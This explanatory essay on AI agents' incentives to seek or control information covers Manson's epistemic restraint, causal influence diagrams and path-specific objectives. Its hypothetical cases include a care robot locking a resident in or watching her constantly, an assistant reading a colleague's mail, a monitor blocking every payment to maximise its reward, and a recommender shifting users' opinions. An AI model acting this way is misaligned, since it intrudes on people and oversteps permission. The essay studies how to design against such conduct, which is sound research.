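Every test gives the wrong answer in at least one case. Counting how many tests each case passes doesn't help, because the first four cases each fail exactly one test and only the assistant's is unacceptable. Requiring a case to pass all five tests would stop the doctor, the scientist and the monitor.

### Where each test goes wrong

The relevance test follows directly from the value of information, but it is too strict. The doctor fails it because no treatment depends on the result of the genetic test, and harmless curiosity often fails it too. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) describes experiments in which rhesus monkeys gave up some juice to learn the outcomes of gambles, although they had no clear use for the information.

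Knowledge that has no use now can also become useful later. In another experiment that Nagel describes, a noisy remote-controlled car chased rats around an arena with a hidden exit. Only the rats that had grown up with toys and tunnels to explore escaped within three minutes. A relevance test limited to the task at hand would have ruled out playing with the toys. But a test that covers every task the agent might ever have would allow almost anything, since nearly any fact could affect some future decision.

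The net benefit test counts how gathering information affects other people. Suppose 2% of patients with a certain symptom have a disease that does 100 points of harm if untreated. Treatment cures it, but the side effects do 5 points of harm. Without more information, the doctor should treat nobody, for an average loss of 2 points. A perfectly accurate biopsy lets the doctor treat only the patients who are ill, which cuts the average loss to 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points. The biopsy's information is therefore worth 1.9 points. If its pain and risk amount to 3 points of harm, the doctor shouldn't order it, even though the result could change the treatment.

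This calculation is harder for the assistant, which can't know how much harm reading an email will do until it has read it. Suppose the answer is worth 3 points to the user, and one email in 50 contains a secret whose discovery would do the colleague 200 points of harm. The average harm is 4 points, so the assistant shouldn't look. If one email in 100 contains such a secret, the average harm is 2 points and looking passes the test. The assistant would have to go through her mail to find out which figure is right. The calculation also ignores the fact that the mailbox is hers.

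The non-interference test would have kept the resident's door unlocked, but it rules out nearly all experiments. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an action as a pair, the variables the agent sets and the variables it observes. For example, the agent might give a volunteer a drug and then measure her blood pressure. The agent values an action for both its immediate payoff and the information it brings.

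A better version of the test, though still far too lax, is whether the agent avoids changing the answer to its question. The trial passes because it changes the volunteers' health but not what the drug does to people like them. Locking the door fails because it changes where the resident will be. However, a robot that set off a fire alarm at night to see how the resident reacted would also pass. So would Unit 731, a Japanese military unit that tested anthrax and plague on Chinese civilians in the Second World War. Manson (2012) discusses the unit in *Epistemic restraint and the vice of curiosity*.

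The safety monitor fails both versions because its job is to change which payments go through. That is fine as long as it blocks only suspicious payments. If its designers gave it a level reward for certainty about what the other system would do next, it could maximize that reward by blocking every payment.

The assistant fails the permission test. Under the norms of most offices, an unlocked mailbox isn't permission to read the messages in it, as the theory of contextual integrity would predict. But formal permission can be much too broad. A user who connects a mailbox so that an assistant can find a dentist's appointment may have given it access to ten years of messages. Institutions can also permit terrible things, as the Japanese army did. And breaking a norm is sometimes right. If the resident is unconscious, reading her messages to find out what she has swallowed could save her life.

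The stopping test catches the robot that films after the medicine has arrived, but it doesn't limit how long information can stay valuable. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, each fraud loses 50,000 points, and each check uses 1 point's worth of computing. Before subtracting the computing, each check is worth 5 points on average, even after a million honest payments. The monitor can therefore pass the test without ever stopping. A robot that must always be ready for the nurse's call can also pass while watching the resident all day.

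Stopping too early is also a fault. Ross (2020), in *The virtue of curiosity*, argues that virtuous curiosity is discerning, exacting and timely, meaning it picks worthwhile questions, pursues them far enough and doesn't get in the way of other inquiries. His example of going on too long is someone who spends years trying to build a perpetual motion machine, but he thinks people more often give up at the first difficulty. His standard mostly concerns whether the inquirer learns anything worthwhile, so it does little to protect the people the inquirer is curious about.

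### Epistemic restraint

Manson traces the idea that curiosity is a vice to Plutarch, who complained of men who peered into carriages and windows to look at women. Augustine and Aquinas added religious objections, such as that studying nature for its own sake distracts people from God. But Aquinas also considered studiousness a virtue, and distinguished it from curiosity partly by the motive for seeking knowledge.

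Manson argues that modern philosophers have studied the virtues that help people acquire knowledge but neglected epistemic restraint, the virtue of not seeking it. He judges an inquiry by what the person wants to know, how they try to find out, what they want it for and the social context. In one of his examples, two chemists want to know whether a substance causes pain, one to develop a treatment for cancer and the other to develop a method of torture. An AI agent usually gets its purpose from whoever sets the task, so an agent that checked only its own methods could still help a torturer or a stalker.

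Another set of examples involves Tom, who is nosy, and his neighbour Jerry, who has cancer. Tom does wrong if he stands outside Jerry's open window to overhear a phone call. He also does wrong if he tries to read Jerry's emails from his own loft, even if he can't make out a word. But he does nothing wrong if he is visiting a relative in hospital, happens to see Jerry leave the cancer ward in distress, and concludes that Jerry has cancer.

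These cases are awkward for measuring intrusion in bits. A penalty based on what Tom actually learned would be zero for the failed attempt and high for the accident. Manson's explanation is that Tom didn't intend to find out anything at the hospital. The philosopher Sam Berstler argues on the podcast *Philosophically Speaking* that even asking a question can violate someone's right to privacy.

Manson's last example is a father who spends an evening at the theatre phoning the babysitter and comparing her answers with the feed from a hidden camera. Manson objects mainly that such checking is incompatible with trust. The same objection applies to a robot that checks on the resident every minute, even if it never sees anything private. It applies much less to a program that checks another program's payments, which is one reason constant monitoring seems acceptable there.

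Intention is hard to establish in a person and harder to define for software. Researchers have proposed asking instead what an agent has an incentive to know and what it has an incentive to change, which doesn't require looking inside the agent.

### Drawing an agent's incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses incentives with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for facts about the world, the agent's decision, and the reward (called utility in the paper). An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent observes that fact before deciding. The arrows never form a loop.

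For the care robot's delivery, the arrows are:

- her room now → sound at the door → robot's decision
- pipes → sound at the door
- her room now → her room on arrival → reward
- robot's decision → reward

Everitt and colleagues define three properties that a fact X can have and give a criterion for checking each one by looking at the arrows.

| Property of X | Definition | What to look for in the diagram |
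|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could earn more if it observed X before deciding | X can provide information about a reward that the decision affects, beyond what the agent's other observations and its decision provide |
| Response incentive | Under every best policy, some change in X would change the decision | A chain of arrows leads from X to the decision, after removing the arrows from useless observations |
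| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's decision can affect its reward by way of X | A chain of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to the reward |

Value of information applies only to facts that the decision can't affect, since an agent can't observe the result of a decision before making it.

To define the control incentive formally, let U be the reward and let X_d be the value that X would have if the decision were d. Setting X to X_d in U gives the reward the agent would get if X changed as though the agent had chosen d, while its actual decision had all its other effects. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some d for which this reward and U have different expected values, given what the agent has observed.

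To check for value of information, one traces paths between X and the reward, ignoring the direction of the arrows at first. Observing a fact in the middle of a path normally blocks that path. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories to eat, based on a step count. Knowing the user's true activity level would be useful, but an estimate of walking distance calculated only from the step count would not, because the program already has that count.

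The rule reverses where two arrows on a path point to the same fact. The path is then open only if the agent observes that fact or something the fact affects. In the flat, the pipes have no effect on where the resident is. But once the robot has heard a sound, knowing whether the pipes were knocking would help it work out whether the resident made the sound, so the pipes have value of information too.

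An agent can benefit from knowing a fact but be unable to respond to it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) mentions a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Knowing the altitude would help the pilot, so it has value of information, but it has no response incentive because nothing the pilot sees depends on it.

The reverse happens in an example from Everitt and colleagues, in which a university predicts applicants' grades from the schools they attended. The researchers assume that race affects which school a student attends, and affects grades only through the school. Adding race to the school data therefore wouldn't improve the predictions, so race has no value of information. But race does have a response incentive, because a student of another race might have gone to another school and received a different prediction.

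### Wanting to know and wanting to change

In the robot's diagram, the resident's present room has value of information and a response incentive. It has no control incentive, because no arrow leads to it from the robot's decision. Her room on arrival has no control incentive either, so the robot has an incentive to find out where she is but not to move her.

Now suppose the task and the reward stay the same, but the robot can lock her door. This adds an arrow from the robot's decision to her room on arrival, which completes a chain from the decision, through her room, to the reward. The robot now has an instrumental control incentive over where she will be.

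Seeking information gives an agent a control incentive over its sensors. Suppose the robot first decides whether to open the bedroom door, and then picks a room by a fixed rule. The first decision affects the door, which affects what the camera shows, then which room the robot enters, and finally the reward. The robot therefore has an incentive to control the door and the camera image, but not the resident's location. Under a more precise version of the non-interference test, the agent may control what it sees, within limits, but not the thing it is trying to find out about.

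Treating the later choice as a fixed rule is a simplification. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the value of information criterion to many diagrams with several decisions. The result applies only when the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed for earlier ones, and it doesn't cover the value of the agent remembering its past decisions. Researchers still use the diagrams for other problems, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to formalise the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

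### What the diagrams cannot show

If the criterion finds no path in the diagram, the agent has no such incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path shows only that the incentive exists for some numbers, which may not be the real ones. For example, the worthless microphone and the useful camera have the same diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria don't help to compare the strength of incentives.

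The diagrams don't show the direction of an incentive either. In the ten-step example, the level reward favoured making the resident more predictable and the gain reward favoured making her less predictable, but a diagram would show the same control incentive for both.

The diagram doesn't show consent, so an arrow from the colleague's mailbox to the assistant's decision looks the same as an arrow from the user's own calendar. A designer could add a node for permission, but it would matter to the agent only if an arrow led from it to the reward.

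The definition of a control incentive also deliberately leaves out side effects. If filming upsets the resident and her distress doesn't affect the robot's reward, the robot has no incentive to upset her, but it will still do so by filming. Much intrusive sensing is harmful in this way, so the resident may not be safe from intrusion even if the diagram shows no control incentive over her.

The most dangerous omission is probably an arrow the designer didn't know to draw. If the designer overlooks that the resident avoids the camera, the diagram will wrongly show no way for the robot to influence where she goes. Everitt and colleagues note that the method requires knowing the causal relationships and works poorly when they change over time. They add that designers often know the relevant arrows, because they chose what the agent observes and what it is rewarded for.

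### Four design responses

Designers can use several measures to make an agent pass these tests, and each works better for some tests than for others. The table shows whether each measure would prevent three kinds of behaviour in a robot that is rewarded for knowing which room the resident is in.

| Measure | Test it mainly serves | Constant watching | Locking her in | Reading her messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
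| A price on each look | Net benefit | If the price is high enough | No | Only if reading has a price too |
| A narrower target | Relevance | No | No | Only if they don't help to find her |
| No access to camera or messages | Permission | While the limit holds | No | While the limit holds |
| A path-specific objective that protects her movements | Non-interference | No | Yes | No |

An observation penalty deducts points for each look, like the penalty for using the bedroom camera. With the gain reward from the ten-step example, the robot still looks at every step if the penalty is no more than about 0.78 points. At a penalty of 0.9, looking again at the very next step would lose points, since that look brings only 0.881 bits. But if the robot skips a step, its uncertainty grows to 0.98 bits and looking gains points again, so its best policy is to look five times in the ten steps. Only a penalty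 of 1 point or more removes its reason to watch.

With the level reward, penalising each look can make matters worse. The robot loses ten times the penalty if it looks at every step, and the penalty plus 0.5 if it looks once and locks the door. These losses are equal when the penalty is about 0.056 points per look. The robot watches the resident all day if the penalty is smaller and locks her in if it is larger, so a designer who raised the penalty above this level to protect her privacy would take away her freedom instead. Penalising the use of one sensor can similarly push the agent towards sources that carry no penalty.

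A narrower target removes the reward for learning irrelevant facts, but private information can still reveal relevant ones, as when the exercise assistant had a reason to go through the user's receipts. Designers can also choose a target that the agent cannot influence. Everitt and colleagues discuss a program that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. It has an incentive to change users' opinions if that makes their clicks easier to predict. Rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences removes this incentive. This fails if the developers train that model on clicks from people whose opinions the posts have already changed.

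Access limits are the simplest way to enforce permission, and access that expires when the job is done also helps meet the stopping test. If the university stops giving its program the applicants' schools, the response incentive on race disappears. But race now has value of information, so if another input correlates with race, the program will use it. Similarly, in the flat, learning the resident's room for certain is worth 1 point to a robot with the bedroom camera and 3 points to a robot without it. Removing one source of information therefore makes the others more valuable, including any that the designer forgot to block.

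### Ignoring what the agent gains by interfering

The last measure in the table changes how the designer scores the agent's actions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe some parts of the world as delicate, such as a person's political beliefs, because a good outcome for them is hard to define and deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. Their approach is to remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate parts rather than try to write a better reward for them.

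A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the designer estimates the reward it would bring if the delicate part turned out as it would have under some default action. Suppose the robot has just seen the resident in the bedroom, and there is a 0.3 probability that she will leave before the robot returns with the medicine.

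| Action | Ordinary expected reward | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the door alone, then go to the bedroom | 7 | 7 |
| Lock the door, then go to the bedroom | 9.5 | 6.5 |

Locking the door deducts 0.5 points and guarantees that she is there. The path-specific score keeps the deduction but assumes that she moves around as she would if the door were unlocked, so the robot gains nothing by locking it. This method doesn't require anyone to judge how bad it is to lock someone in.

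Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, the second agent takes the short way, because it can now do so without using the person as a means, and nothing in its objective gives it a reason to pull them out.

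Protecting the resident's movements doesn't stop the robot in the flat from watching her, because it can watch her without changing where she goes. A designer could extend the idea by treating the robot's knowledge of her messages as the delicate part. The robot would then score each action as if it had learned nothing from the messages, so it would gain nothing by opening them. If it came across a message by accident, it could still use what it had read. Manson similarly concludes that Tom did nothing wrong by noticing Jerry at the hospital, although Jerry might want Tom to keep quiet about it.

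Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a simulated recommender, ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service. Three versions of the objective slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

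The method also requires a good causal model. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't establish how much of an effect passes through the delicate part, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to observe at least some of the delicate part, which is hard for beliefs and may require intrusive sensing. And someone has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. The resident may count her messages as delicate, while her daughter, who worries about falls and missed doses, may want the robot to read them.
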